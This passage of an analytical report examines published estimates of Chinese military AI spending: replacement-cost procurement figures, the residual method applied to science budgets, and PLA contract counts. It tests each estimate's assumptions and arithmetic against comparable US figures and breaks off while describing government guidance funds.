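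Fravel and colleagues offer a check that doesn't depend on exchange rates. They argue that if China were spending nearly $700 billion a year, it should have more advanced fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than it does. This argument is weaker than it looks, because today's fleet also reflects the much smaller budgets of 20 years ago. Comparing Chinese and American weapons deliveries in a single year would be a better test of current spending.

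### What China's new weapons would cost the Pentagon

In a study published in December 2026, the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimated that China spent $158 billion on military procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. CBS News reported the study first. According to the consultancy, China took the lead in 2022, by about $3 billion, and the gap has widened since, while the Pentagon has put more of its money into operations, maintenance and civilian staff.

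Jackie Deal, who founded the consultancy, says it estimated what the United States would have to pay for comparable systems rather than converting Chinese spending into dollars, Hindustan Times reported. This method, called replacement costing, is useful here because China publishes no figure for weapons purchases. The analyst needs to know only what China bought and what comparable systems cost in America.

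It also means that the $158 billion is not what China spent. Suppose the PLA navy buys 100 boats at the equivalent of $5 million each, and an American yard would charge $15 million for the same boat. China has spent $500 million, but replacement costing gives $1.5 billion. If American yards raised their prices by 10%, the estimate for China would also rise by 10%, though nothing had changed in China. Pricing both countries' purchases at American costs also tends to make China's look larger relative to America's, because each country buys more of what it can make cheaply. Using Chinese costs would probably make America's purchases look relatively larger.

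The claim that China outspends the Pentagon on equipment depends almost entirely on how the analyst prices Chinese equipment. China's official figure for equipment in 2024 was 708 billion yuan, or $98 billion at the market rate, and it covers research, maintenance and storage as well as purchases. For China to match the Pentagon's $152 billion for procurement alone, a yuan would have to buy at least one and a half times as much weaponry as the market rate implies, or China would have to be buying a lot of weapons outside its official budget. At the World Bank's equipment rate, the Chinese figure is $76 billion, half of the American one. The consultancy may still be right about the volume of hardware, since China has built the world's largest navy by number of hulls and it is hard to believe it paid American prices.

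Press accounts contrast the study with a warning from Michael Swaine, a senior fellow at the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, that "threat inflation is a major problem in evaluating China's military capabilities". Swaine wrote this in June 2022, more than four years before the study appeared, so he was not commenting on the $158 billion estimate. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reports that other researchers object to using purchasing power parity to compare the two countries' costs.

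Deal replies that the study priced comparable American systems and did no conversion. This answers the arithmetic part of the purchasing power objection, but it doesn't fully answer Swaine's concern, because someone still has to decide which American system is comparable. If a Chinese fighter is less capable than the American one used to price it, the estimate is too high. Deal also points to satellite images of a Chengdu Aircraft Corporation site that expanded between 2019 and 2024, probably to mass-produce the J-20 stealth fighter. The images are good evidence that China is building more aircraft, but they can't show how a J-20 compares with an American jet.

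Replacement costing would be a poor base for an AI estimate. Analysts calculate the AI share of Chinese contracts from yuan spent at Chinese prices, so multiplying that share by the $158 billion replacement-cost figure would value Chinese software at American prices. The result would be neither what China paid nor a careful estimate of what the Pentagon would pay.

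## Estimating the AI share of Chinese military research

SIPRI's largest addition to China's official military budget is research paid for from the government's science budget, and outsiders cannot see what that research is. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to estimate how much of it could be going to AI. The $2.7 billion ceiling comes from this paper, written for CSET when some sources claimed that China was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI research.

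Acharya and Arnold used what this report calls the residual method. The analyst takes all government science spending, subtracts what the finance ministry itemises, treats the remainder as possibly military, and assumes that some share of it pays for AI. They attached "very low certainty" to the military result and asked readers to treat it only as a rough order of magnitude.

### From 832.7 billion yuan to 19 billion

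The calculation has only a few steps. The starting figure covers both central and local governments.

| Step | Billion yuan, 2018 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government science spending | 832.7 | Finance ministry accounts |
| Spending the ministry itemises | 523.9 | Finance ministry accounts |
| Unexplained remainder | 308.8 | Subtraction |
| Research, at 60% of the remainder | about 185 | A study of central government spending in 2011 |
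| AI, at 10% of the research | about 19 | Civilian research programmes in 2018 and 2019 |

The last line is $2.7 billion at 6.9 yuan to the dollar. If AI's share were 1% instead of 10%, the figure would be about 1.9 billion yuan, or $0.3 billion.

Acharya and Arnold thought it "highly unlikely" that the whole remainder was military. They used all of it because they wanted an upper bound.

The 60% figure allows for science spending on things other than research. It comes from Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, whose work SIPRI also uses. They attributed 105.9 billion yuan of undisclosed central science spending in 2011 to defence agencies and estimated that 60.9 billion of it, or 57.5%, was research and development.

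If military research spending rose from 60.9 billion yuan in 2011 to 185 billion in 2018, it grew by 17% a year. The public research spending that China reports to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by 12.7% a year over a similar period. At that rate, military research spending would have reached about 140 billion yuan in 2018, and the AI ceiling would be $2 billion. Acharya and Arnold considered the faster growth plausible.

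The 185 billion yuan figure is also close to the roughly 173 billion that Tian and Su's method gives for research in 2019. This agreement is weaker support than a match between independent estimates would be, because both figures rely on the same 2011 data.

### Where the 1% to 10% comes from

China publishes nothing about how its military divides research money among technologies. Acharya and Arnold had no evidence that the military spends a much larger or smaller share on AI than civilian agencies do, so they used the civilian share for the military too.

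For basic research, Acharya and Arnold looked at the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's largest funder of it. They searched the titles and abstracts of its 2018 grants for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the money. In the foundation's own breakdown of its main programme, AI received 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. Acharya and Arnold settled on 1% to 3% as AI's share.

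Applied research was harder. They used the National Key R&D Programs, in which the government invites bids for projects on practical problems. They reviewed 40 funding calls from October 2018 to August 2019, which described 594 sub-projects and offered 13.6 billion yuan, and they applied two keyword rules:

- Under the strict rule, a sub-project counted if its description mentioned AI or intelligent systems, or used keywords for AI methods. This gave 22 sub-projects.
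- Under the generous rule, it counted if its description, or that of its parent programme, had a word like "smart", "robot" or "autonomous". This gave 85.

The calls gave a budget for each programme but not for its sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that each sub-project got an equal share. On that assumption, AI received 3% of the money under the strict rule and 13% under the generous one. They then cut the 13% to 10%, because much of that money was for robotics and "smart" industry or infrastructure, and probably paid for a lot of hardware. The cut is reasonable, but it is a judgement, and the $2.7 billion estimate depends on it.

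Even the strict rule is fairly loose, since a description could meet it just by containing both "intelligent" and "system". Searches for specific techniques, such as neural networks, found nothing because the descriptions weren't that detailed. The 22 sub-projects are therefore the ones that officials described as AI or something like it, which aren't necessarily the ones that involved AI.

The 1% at the bottom of the military range matches the low figure for basic research, and the 10% at the top is the trimmed figure for applied research. As a rough check, Acharya and Arnold searched for AI keywords and found them in 3.2% of Chinese academic articles from 2018 and in the names or descriptions of fewer than 10% of 230 state-backed laboratories. Both results support "several percent" for Chinese science as a whole, but neither is evidence about the military. The military's share could be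 higher because it doesn't fund crop research, or lower because it pays for jet engines and missiles.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.5 | 2.7 |
| Research is 57.5% of the remainder, as Sun and Cao found | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| The whole remainder is research | 30.9 | 4.5 |
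| Only half of the remainder is military | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Only the central government's part is military | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| AI gets 13% of the research, with no trimming | 24.1 | 3.5 |
| AI gets 3% | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| AI gets 1% | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The result depends most on the AI share, since raising that share from 1% to 13% multiplies the result by 13. It depends least on the research share. Even the extreme assumption that everything is research raises the result by only two-thirds.

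Including local governments more than triples the upper estimate. Sun and Cao studied only central spending. Acharya and Arnold applied the same inference to local spending, partly because the central government's unexplained spending in 2018 was only 88 billion yuan, less than the 105.9 billion that Sun and Cao had found for 2011. They doubted that military research had shrunk and suspected that some of it had moved into local accounts.

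(The footnote that gives the 88 billion puts the local part at 300 billion, which would make 388 billion altogether. The total of 308.8 billion follows directly from the ministry's figures, so the local number is presumably a slip for about 221 billion.)

The $2.7 billion is better described as a high estimate of military AI research hidden in the science budget than as a ceiling on all the PLA's AI research. The calculation leaves out the defence budget, which is a separate account. The equipment part of that budget, 429 billion yuan in 2017, also pays for research and testing. If, purely for illustration, a fifth of it went to research and a tenth of that to AI, the total would rise by 8.6 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion.

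News coverage can omit these caveats. MIT Technology Review presented the CSET estimates as evidence that China was not greatly outspending the United States on military AI, but later corrected the article to be more cautious about the military figures.

### The Institute for Defense Analyses check

In February 2020 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres funded by the US government, published *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The study covers only civilian AI funding, but its results matter here because Acharya and Arnold based their estimate of AI's share of military research on civilian programmes.

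Colvin and colleagues wanted to know which Chinese spending could fairly go next to the US government's figure for civilian AI research. They required four things:

- The central government spends the money.
- The money is mainly for AI.
- The money is mainly for research and development.
- The government is likely to actually spend it, as opposed to just announcing it.

They then had to decide what "mainly for AI" meant. In an earlier paper, *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures for Research* (2019), Colvin, Babou and colleagues had planned to accept any project that described itself as AI, because they knew of no official US definition precise enough to apply. By 2020 they had a definition from the US programme that coordinates federal computing research, which had published a budget sorted into 11 categories. They counted a project as AI only if it didn't mainly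 belong in another category, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis.

By these standards they found $138 million of Chinese spending for 2018 that was at least partly comparable with American spending: $32 million in NSFC grants, $24 million in the National Key R&D Programs and $82 million in a "megaproject" for new-generation AI. They present the total as a lower bound. It isn't really an annual figure, because they assumed that the megaproject's budget covered its whole duration, which for such projects is meant to be three to five years. They also had to assume that this budget was spread evenly over the megaproject's 16 research tasks, 10 of which they classed as AI.

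For the NSFC, they estimated that AI received about 1% of the money, the same as CSET's low figure. For the National Key R&D Programs, they estimated 0.7%, compared with CSET's 3% to 13%. They examined about 60% more money than CSET, 22 billion yuan across 1,216 projects, but they attribute the gap mainly to how they decided what counted as AI. A keyword search found 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions they found that many had little or nothing to do with AI. They classified only 11 projects, worth 162 million yuan, as AI.

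They put another 33 projects, worth 610 million yuan, into neighbouring categories. Adding these to the 11 raises the share from 0.7% to 3.5%, slightly above what CSET's strict rule gives. So the two teams may not disagree much about what the programmes were funding, and a large part of the gap comes from how the US government defines AI.

The rules that Colvin and colleagues used define AI too narrowly for estimating military AI spending. Under them, a swarm of drones is a networked physical system and a self-driving vehicle is a robot, so neither counts as AI. Using their 0.7% in the residual method would give a ceiling of $0.2 billion, but it would exclude much of what the PLA means by intelligentization. The 3.5% seems a better guide, although it includes some data and networking projects that an army might not consider AI. It gives about $0.9 billion for 2018 if the whole remainder is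 military, and less if it isn't.

Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the Chinese government's total spending on civilian AI research. The two programmes with enough public data to analyse in full accounted for only about 10% of the $60 billion that China's central and local governments spent on non-defence research in 2018. They doubted anyone could analyse the other 90% as closely, because even programmes that award money through open competition had been hard to trace. They added that both teams had picked programmes already known to fund AI, so extending the results to all research could overestimate the total.

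These objections are stronger for the military estimate, because Acharya and Arnold applied a share from open civilian programmes to money that has no published description. Their method is defensible for finding an order of magnitude, which is all they claimed to do, but it isn't precise enough to compare, say, $2.7 billion one year with $3 billion the next.

### Repeating the calculation with newer accounts

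Acharya and Arnold covered only 2018 because they had funding calls for only a short period, but they hoped to extend the work to other years. In 2021, Fedasiuk and colleagues still used the 2018 figure as their upper bound.

The budget tables are not the obstacle to estimating the AI share. China's Ministry of Finance published the 2022 accounts in the same form in its *National General Public Budget Expenditure* (2023), with eight itemised lines under science. Its separate tables for local and central government show which level of government spent the unexplained part.

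| Billion yuan | 2018 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government science spending | 832.7 | 1,003.2 |
| Itemised | 523.9 | 617.1 |
| Unexplained remainder | 308.8 | 386.1 |
| Central part of the remainder | 88 | 79.2 |
| Local part of the remainder | about 221 | 306.9 |
| AI ceiling, with the 2019 assumptions | 18.5 | 23.2 |

The new ceiling is $3.4 billion at the old exchange rate. The increase comes entirely from local government money. Counting only central government money, the ceiling would be $0.7 billion, slightly lower than in 2018.

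Some local science money surely reaches arms makers and military laboratories, but probably far less than 307 billion yuan. According to the ministry's *Local Governments' General Public Budget Expenditure* (2023), local governments paid only 25.3 billion yuan of the 1,475 billion that China reported as defence spending in 2022, or less than 2%. It would be odd if they paid for four-fifths of the military research in the science budget.

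An unexplained remainder can have causes other than secrecy. The ministry introduces its lines with "among them", so the list may not be complete. In the 2022 accounts, the education lines add up exactly to the education total, while the transport lines fall short by 39 billion yuan, or 3%. This may well be because civil aviation has no line. Most categories also end with a line for "other" spending, but science doesn't, so part of its remainder could be miscellaneous civilian spending. Still, 38% of science spending is not itemized, which is hard to explain by untidy bookkeeping alone.

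The residual method can also miss military research included in the itemised lines. The ministry's *2023 Central Government Expenditure Budget Table* (2023) lists 144 billion yuan for applied research in 2022 as a single line, although the local accounts break theirs down. The method treats this entire amount, 45% of central science spending, as civilian.

For a new estimate, the central remainder looks like the best starting point, with the local part as a generous upper case. SIPRI's *National Budget Archive* lists the 2022 accounts and the 2023 central budget. Total government science spending reached nearly 1.06 trillion yuan in 2023, according to Xinhua's *China's annual sci-tech expenditure up 6.4 pct in past 6 years* (2024).

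The central government still publishes separate figures for basic and applied research. In the 2026 budget they are 116.9 billion and 156.9 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year*. The $58 billion total is a little over 400 billion yuan at the article's exchange rate, which leaves almost 130 billion for everything else. The other itemised lines came to only 17 billion in the 2023 budget. Unless those lines have grown a great deal, the central remainder is now around 110 billion yuan, well above the 75 billion budgeted for 2023. This is a rough calculation from a rounded total, but it suggests the decline in the central remainder has reversed.

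The estimate of AI's share is much more out of date than the budget figures. Acharya and Arnold found that the NSFC's spending on AI grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018, before large language models. If AI's share of military research had reached 20% by 2022, which is only a guess, the ceiling for that year would be $6.7 billion with local money and $1.4 billion without it. The foundation still publishes yearly accounts, most recently *2024 年度部门决算* (2025), but an analyst would need to check individual grants and funding calls to find out how much of the money now goes to AI.

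## Counting the Chinese military's AI contracts

Acharya and Arnold had to use AI's share of civilian science to calculate their $2.7 billion ceiling. Two years later, Fedasiuk and colleagues used AI's share of the Chinese military's own purchases. They counted the equipment contracts that the PLA and its state-owned suppliers announced during eight months of 2020, calculated the fraction that concerned AI, and applied that fraction to the PLA's equipment budget. This contract-count method produced the estimate of $1.6 billion a year that newspapers still print.

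The counting is careful, and other analysts could repeat most of it. The method becomes less reliable when it converts the number of contracts into a sum of money.

### From 66,207 records to 343 contracts

The records date from 30 March to 1 December 2020. Fewer than a third announce a winner, so Fedasiuk and colleagues first had to pick those out. The rest are mostly calls for bids, price inquiries, lists of requirements, corrections and cancellations.

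| Step | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Procurement records of all kinds | 66,207 |
| Notices awarding an equipment contract, including software | 21,086 |
| Awards open to the public | 18,354 |
| Awards with any of 14 keywords in the name | 523 |
| Awards that concern AI or autonomy, after a manual check | 343 |

Dividing 343 by 18,354 gives 1.87%, which they round to 1.9%. (Their breakdown by type of notice lists 18,573 public awards instead of 18,354. Using that number would give 1.8%.)

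Fedasiuk and colleagues began with narrow keywords such as "machine learning", then broadened the list to miss fewer contracts. The final 14 keywords include "algorithm", "automatic", "unmanned", "prediction", "robot" and the letters "AI". The Chinese word for "learning" also matched contracts for military education, and "automatic" matched contracts for factory machinery, so the researchers reviewed the 523 matches by hand and removed 180.

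They kept off-the-shelf drones, "intelligent" weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution. They dropped moulds for making drones, wing parts, and welding or drilling machines with no clear connection to AI.

Some of the contracts that remained are far from what most people would call military AI. The Ground Force bought a $275,000 packaging system for bullets, and the air force bought an "intelligent" phone network. Another contract paid for algorithms to calculate how deep a projectile penetrates, and Fedasiuk and colleagues filed it under autonomous vehicles. The navy's Submarine Academy bought ship-tracking data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their positions. A search for the letters "AI" would match the abbreviation, though the word "automatic" may have matched first.

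The search can also miss contracts that do involve AI. A contract whose name mentioned only a "neural network" or "target recognition" would match none of the 14 keywords. Fedasiuk and colleagues don't estimate how many contracts they missed, so the 1.9% could be too high or too low even as a simple count of contracts.

They then sorted the 343 contracts by use. Autonomous vehicles came first with 121 contracts, or 35%, followed by intelligence and surveillance with 63 and maintenance and logistics with 38. As a check, they also sorted the contracts with Elicit, a research assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Its labels matched theirs for half of the contracts. After one researcher reviewed the mismatches and changed some labels, the share that matched rose to 62%, and they settled the rest themselves. The 35% for vehicles is therefore rough, and the later comparison with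 the United States depends on it.

### From 343 contracts to $1.6 billion

Fedasiuk and colleagues assumed that equipment still took 41% of the defence budget, as it had in 2017. That would be about $86 billion of the official 2021 budget of $209 billion, and AI's 1.87% share of the equipment spending would be $1.6 billion.

The contracts are from 2020, but the budget is from 2021. The official budget had been growing by more than 6% a year, so using the 2020 budget would lower the result slightly, to about $1.5 billion. A much larger error can come from treating the share of contracts as a share of spending, which is correct only if AI contracts cost as much on average as the others.

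A made-up navy shows how far apart the two shares can be. It awards 100 contracts in a year:

- one destroyer for $500 million
- 97 orders of supplies at $1 million each
- two pieces of AI software at $250,000 each

AI accounts for 2% of the navy's contracts but only $0.5 million of its $597.5 million in spending. The contract-count method would put AI spending at about $12 million, 24 times the actual amount.

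The method can also underestimate AI spending. If one of the two AI contracts were for $50 million of autonomous drones, AI would make up almost 8% of the money, but the method would count only about a quarter of that spending.

### What the contracts add up to

Of the 343 contracts, 205 gave a price. The cheapest was an alarm system for $1,300, and the most expensive was a $3 million platform for managing drone data. The average was about $240,000, and together they came to $49 million. (An endnote gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which would be about $500 million. But 205 contracts at an average of 1.7 million yuan make about 350 million yuan, so the endnote is ten times too high.)

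Two adjustments turn this into a yearly figure:

| Step | Total |
| --- | --- |
| The 205 contracts with a price | $49 million |
| All 343, if the others cost the same on average | $82 million |
| Twelve months instead of eight, at the same rate | $123 million |

Both adjustments are guesses. Chinese military buyers may rush to commit money in December, before the budget year ends, and December is one of the missing months. The calculation also leaves out the roughly one in eight award notices that were confidential or secret. If those contracts had the same AI share and prices as the public ones, the total would be about $140 million.

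The published estimate of $1.6 billion is 13 times the $123 million. For the 343 contracts to amount to $1.6 billion a year, their average price would have had to be $3.1 million, which is more than the highest known price among them.

Adjusting for Chinese prices doesn't close the gap. Fedasiuk and colleagues write that the contracts look small even at purchasing power parity, but they say the yuan has more than four times the dollar's purchasing power. They seem to have misread the parity rate, which is about four yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the average contract is worth about $400,000 instead of $240,000.

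A charitable explanation for the factor of 13 is that the public awards cover only a small part of the equipment budget. If AI contracts cost about as much as the other public ones, all 18,354 awards together would come to about $6.6 billion a year, or about 8% of that budget. The $1.6 billion would then be right if AI had the same share of the other 92%. But that 92% presumably includes the warships, fighter jets and missiles, and a count of small public orders is almost no evidence of how much AI is in those.

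An analyst could remove part of the problem by adding up every public award that gives a price and calculating what fraction of the money went to AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues don't publish the total for all awards, so their report alone isn't enough for this.

### Why $1.6 billion is not a floor

In its summary of the study, CSET gives $1.6 billion as an estimated minimum and considers it "likely" that the PLA spends more. Fedasiuk and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the report and the conclusion. In the body, they say the estimate holds if public contracts reflect how the PLA ranks different technologies. In the conclusion, they write that the PLA "may" spend more than $1.6 billion and that it awarded AI contracts worth "at least $49 million" in the eight months.

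The argument that the most expensive AI projects are probably secret is strong. The Pentagon counts an acquisition programme as major when its lifetime procurement costs reach $2.79 billion, and the largest AI contract with a listed price in the Chinese sample is about 900 times smaller. The PLA surely has big programmes that the sample doesn't include, some of them involving AI.

The argument, though, supports only the claim that the PLA spends more than the roughly $0.1 billion a year in the public contracts. It doesn't support "more than $1.6 billion", because the multiplication already includes $1.5 billion of AI spending for the unseen part of the budget. A secret drone programme costing $2 billion a year would make that claim true, but the 343 contracts would not be evidence for it.

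Their other argument, that much AI money goes into research rather than finished products, is weaker. The equipment line also covers research and testing, so 1.9% of it already includes some AI research. Only research the government funds from other accounts, such as the science budget, would add to that figure.

A floor should be a number that actual spending is very unlikely to fall below. The contracts support a floor of $49 million for eight months of 2020, or somewhat over $0.1 billion a year with the adjustments. The $1.6 billion figure is better described as an order-of-magnitude guess. It may well be too low, but the method could also have made it too high, and it isn't possible to tell which from the published data.

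### Other shares and other budgets

The method is easy to rerun with different inputs. All the shares below come from the 2020 contracts.

| Share of contracts | Equipment total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9%, the published share | $86 billion, from the official 2021 budget | $1.6 billion |
| 1.2%, leaving out autonomous vehicles | $86 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2.8%, all 523 keyword matches | $86 billion | $2.5 billion |
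| 5.0%, awards by the service branches only | $86 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 1.9% | $98 billion, from the official 2024 budget | $1.8 billion |
| 1.9% | $158 billion, the Long Term Strategy Group's procurement estimate for 2024 | $3.0 billion |

The 5.0% row, which covers only the military's own purchases, deserves more attention than it has had. Only about 1% of the awards by other buyers, mostly state-owned arms makers, concerned AI. When an aircraft maker buys ball bearings, it is buying parts for something the air force will pay for later. Because the equipment budget is the military's money, there is a case for dividing it up using only the military's purchases, which gives an estimate of $4.3 billion.

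The case isn't conclusive, because the service branches' public awards probably leave out most of their big weapons. The share also ranges across branches from 3.9% in the Strategic Support Force to 8.5% in the Ground Force. The air force's 5.0% is ten of 199 contracts. An analyst who uses 5.0% instead of 1.9% gets a result 2.7 times as high from the same records, but they don't show which share is better.

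The last row combines two numbers from the same December 2026 CBS News article. Its result is nearly double the 2020 figure, but it reflects no new evidence about AI. The $158 billion is also a replacement-cost estimate, so the $3.0 billion applies a share of Chinese contracts to a total based on American prices.

### The comparison with the United States

CSET's summary describes the PLA's investment in AI as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". Fedasiuk and colleagues based this on comparing an estimate of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion for China with the Pentagon's 2020 spending, which they put at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems.

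The result of the comparison depends on whether it includes the second American range. The Chinese figure includes autonomous vehicles, so the American figure should too, unless an analyst removes them from the Chinese figure.

| What the analyst counts | China | United States, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI and autonomous systems | $1.6 billion | $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion |
| AI without vehicles | about $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion |

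On the first line, the United States spent between one and a half and three times as much as China. On the second, the two are about equal, so the parity claim survives if it is only about AI in the narrow sense and if the $1.6 billion is right. (Taking out 35% of the money because vehicles are 35% of the contracts repeats the mistake of treating a count as money, so the $1.0 billion is even less certain than the $1.6 billion.)

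Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in an endnote, noting that most American analyses count autonomy separately from AI, while their Chinese keywords cover both. They also warn that the two countries define AI and count spending differently. The summary keeps the conclusion but omits the warning. In 2021 the South China Morning Post went slightly further than the summary, reporting that China's military could be spending as much as the United States on AI "or even more".

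The American figures also differ in covering research and development, not purchases. Their upper ends appear to come from *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is* (Peltier 2020). Peltier took public descriptions of more than 10,000 Pentagon research programmes, sorted 1,200 by hand, and trained a model on those to sort the rest. Each programme went into a single category even if it funded several technologies. For fiscal 2020, the model put $1.36 billion under AI and $3.5 billion under autonomy.

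Peltier calls these estimates rough and gives a reason to think the AI figure is too high. The model's estimate for AI research in fiscal 2021 was $1.98 billion, while the Pentagon reported $841 million. If the model overcounted by the same factor for 2020, the $1.36 billion estimate for that year should be about $0.6 billion. However, the Pentagon's definition may be too narrow.

Fedasiuk and colleagues' other source is an earlier CSET study, *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), which is presumably where the lower ends come from. It used public data on the Pentagon's science and technology programme, which is the early part of military research. Its figures would therefore leave out most of the money for developing weapons and all of the money for buying them.

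So the comparison sets Chinese equipment spending against American research spending. A comparison of research spending alone would use Acharya and Arnold's range for China, $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion in 2018. The American figures for AI fall within that range, so it can't show which country spent more.

The method used for the PLA's budget can also be applied to the Pentagon's. For fiscal 2021, the Pentagon requested $107 billion for research and development and $137 billion for purchases. AI and autonomy, at $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, would be 2.3% to 4.5% of the research and development request. Applying those shares to research and purchases together gives roughly $6 billion to $11 billion, or about 3.5 to 7 times the PLA's $1.6 billion.

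The $6 billion estimate for the Pentagon is almost certainly too high, since AI presumably takes a bigger share of research than of purchases. But the $1.6 billion estimate for the PLA may be too high in the same way, because both apply AI's share of the visible part of a budget to the whole. An analyst who accepts the PLA figure has little reason to reject the Pentagon's, and if both are right, the two were far from parity in 2020.

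### The awards of 2023 and 2024

The successor study came out in September 2025. McFaul and colleagues gathered the PLA's AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, mainly to find out who its suppliers are. They sorted the notices in four steps:

1. They searched for more than 300 Chinese terms, from "machine learning" to "exoskeleton", to find candidates.
2. They checked the titles of the candidates against two further lists, one of words that suggest AI and one of words that suggest something else, such as "hospital" or "canteen".
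3. They gave each notice to an OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 mini, with a definition of what counts as AI.
4. If the word lists and the model agreed, they accepted the answer. If not, a person read the notice and decided.

McFaul and colleagues define AI contracts broadly. They exclude medical projects but otherwise count any award that "may" involve AI systems, hardware that could run or carry them, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. Their list of words that suggest AI includes "software", "server", "data" and "simulation", as well as "Beidou", the name of China's satellite navigation system. The language model could classify a contract containing one of these words as unrelated to AI. If it classified the contract as AI-related, though, a person didn't necessarily read the notice, so an ordinary database contract could be counted. The researchers checked a sample by hand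 and consider the sorting accurate, but they don't report an error rate.

Of the 2,857 contracts, 2,090 have a known price. These total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, close to the 2020 average of $240,000. If the contracts without a known price have the same average value, the total for the two years is about $730 million. Some of the data for January to April 2023 is missing, so the yearly total is between $370 million, if the missing part is negligible, and $440 million, if all the data from those months is missing. That is about a quarter of $1.6 billion.

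The scaling probably overestimates spending slightly, because contracts with universities and research institutes lacked a price more often than the others (36% of the time, against a little over 20%) and were also among the cheapest.

To measure change over time, McFaul and colleagues compare May to December of each year, which avoids the missing months. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20%. They print 16%, perhaps because they divided the increase by the later number, which gives 16.8%. The value of the contracts rose 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

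They conclude that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI purchases over the two years, but warn that the missing data rules out definitive conclusions. The total value of the contracts rose by only $20 million. The dataset includes one big-data contract worth $5.1 million, and four of that size would account for the whole increase. The PLA may also have published a larger share of its awards in 2024 than in 2023. The numbers are consistent with real growth but are weak evidence of it.

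CSET's two datasets on the Chinese military's AI contracts didn't count the same thing, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of growth. The first has 343 contracts from eight months of 2020, with known prices totaling $49 million. The second has 1,249 contracts from eight months of 2024, with known prices totaling $183 million. Both the number of contracts and the total of known prices are more than three and a half times as high in the second dataset.

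| | 2020 awards | 2023 and 2024 awards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First search | 14 keywords | More than 300 terms |
| Who decided what was AI | The researchers, after reading 523 notices | Word lists and a language model, with people settling disagreements |
| Borderline cases | Needed a clear connection to AI | Counted if they "may" involve AI, including data work |
| Buyers | Service branches for 55%; arms makers and academies for most of the rest | Mostly the PLA, less often arms makers |
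| Contracts with a known price | 60% | 73% |
| Public awards of all kinds in the sample | 18,354 | Not published |

A wider search finds more contracts even if the military's purchases haven't changed. Some of the increase is probably real, since the PLA is very unlikely to have ignored the language models that appeared after 2022, but the two totals aren't enough to determine how much.

The last row shows why there is no newer version of the $1.6 billion estimate. Without the total number of awards in 2023 and 2024, nobody can calculate the share that concerned AI and apply it to the equipment budget. McFaul and colleagues don't estimate total spending.

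Outsiders could still measure the trend properly, because CSET has put the raw award data from the 2020 study on GitHub. An analyst could apply the 2025 word lists and definition to the 2020 awards and recount them. If the new count for 2020 came out near 1,000, most of the apparent growth would come from the wider definition. If it stayed near 343, the PLA would really have been announcing several times as many AI contracts by 2024, provided that both collections caught a similar share of what it published.

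## Chinese civilian AI money that may serve the military

Contract counts leave out what a company spent developing its product, and in China the state often supplies some of that money through investment funds with civilian aims. If an army can adapt civilian AI for war, analysts must decide whether to include this investment in the military total. The most quoted figure for it is $184 billion over 24 years, or about $7.7 billion a year, nearly five times CSET's annual figure of $1.6 billion.

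### Is all AI military AI?

The Next Web's *Why China’s ‘military AI budget’ is irrelevant* (2019) makes the simplest case for counting all Chinese AI spending, including civilian spending. The article, a response to Acharya and Arnold's estimate, compares AI to electricity or the atomic bomb and argues that because AI is a science, nobody can confine a discovery to one use. For example, it suggests that the Chinese retailer Alibaba's software for judging outfits could also help missiles find their targets. On this view, it makes no difference whether a government classifies a grant as defence, education or civilian research.

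The argument is more plausible for China, which has a policy of military-civil fusion, than for most countries. Colvin and colleagues also note that the Chinese government has more influence over private firms than Western governments have over theirs.

Civilian AI work can add to military capability, since methods for recognising images carry over from one use to another. But an army that wants a missile to recognise ships still has to pay for sensor data, rugged hardware and test firings. Estimates of military AI spending are meant to measure those costs, which are hard to see in a total that counts all civilian AI spending, including fashion software.

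The rule also has to apply to the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion for 2025, nearly five times what the Pentagon requested under its AI heading for 2027. The report also calculates that US private investment was 23 times China's, which implies about $12 billion for China. Adding the full $184 billion that the Chinese state invested over 24 years brings China's total to $196 billion, still far below the American figure for one year. In 2019, Acharya and Arnold wrote that a fair comparison that included Chinese state funds would also have to include American equity investment, and would probably favour the United States.

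An analyst could count only a fraction of the civilian money. Colvin and colleagues considered something similar for state-owned companies, whose research budgets the government partly determines. They gave up because they would have had to justify a fraction for each company, and probably for each expenditure. Dual-use money (money for technology with both civilian and military uses) raises the same difficulty, so a flat 10% or 20% would be a guess.

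### From an announcement to a payment

Most of the large Chinese sums that appear in these arguments come from guidance funds, state-backed investment funds that take stakes in companies. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, describe how they work, using hundreds of Chinese documents:

1. A ministry, province or city announces a fund with a target size.
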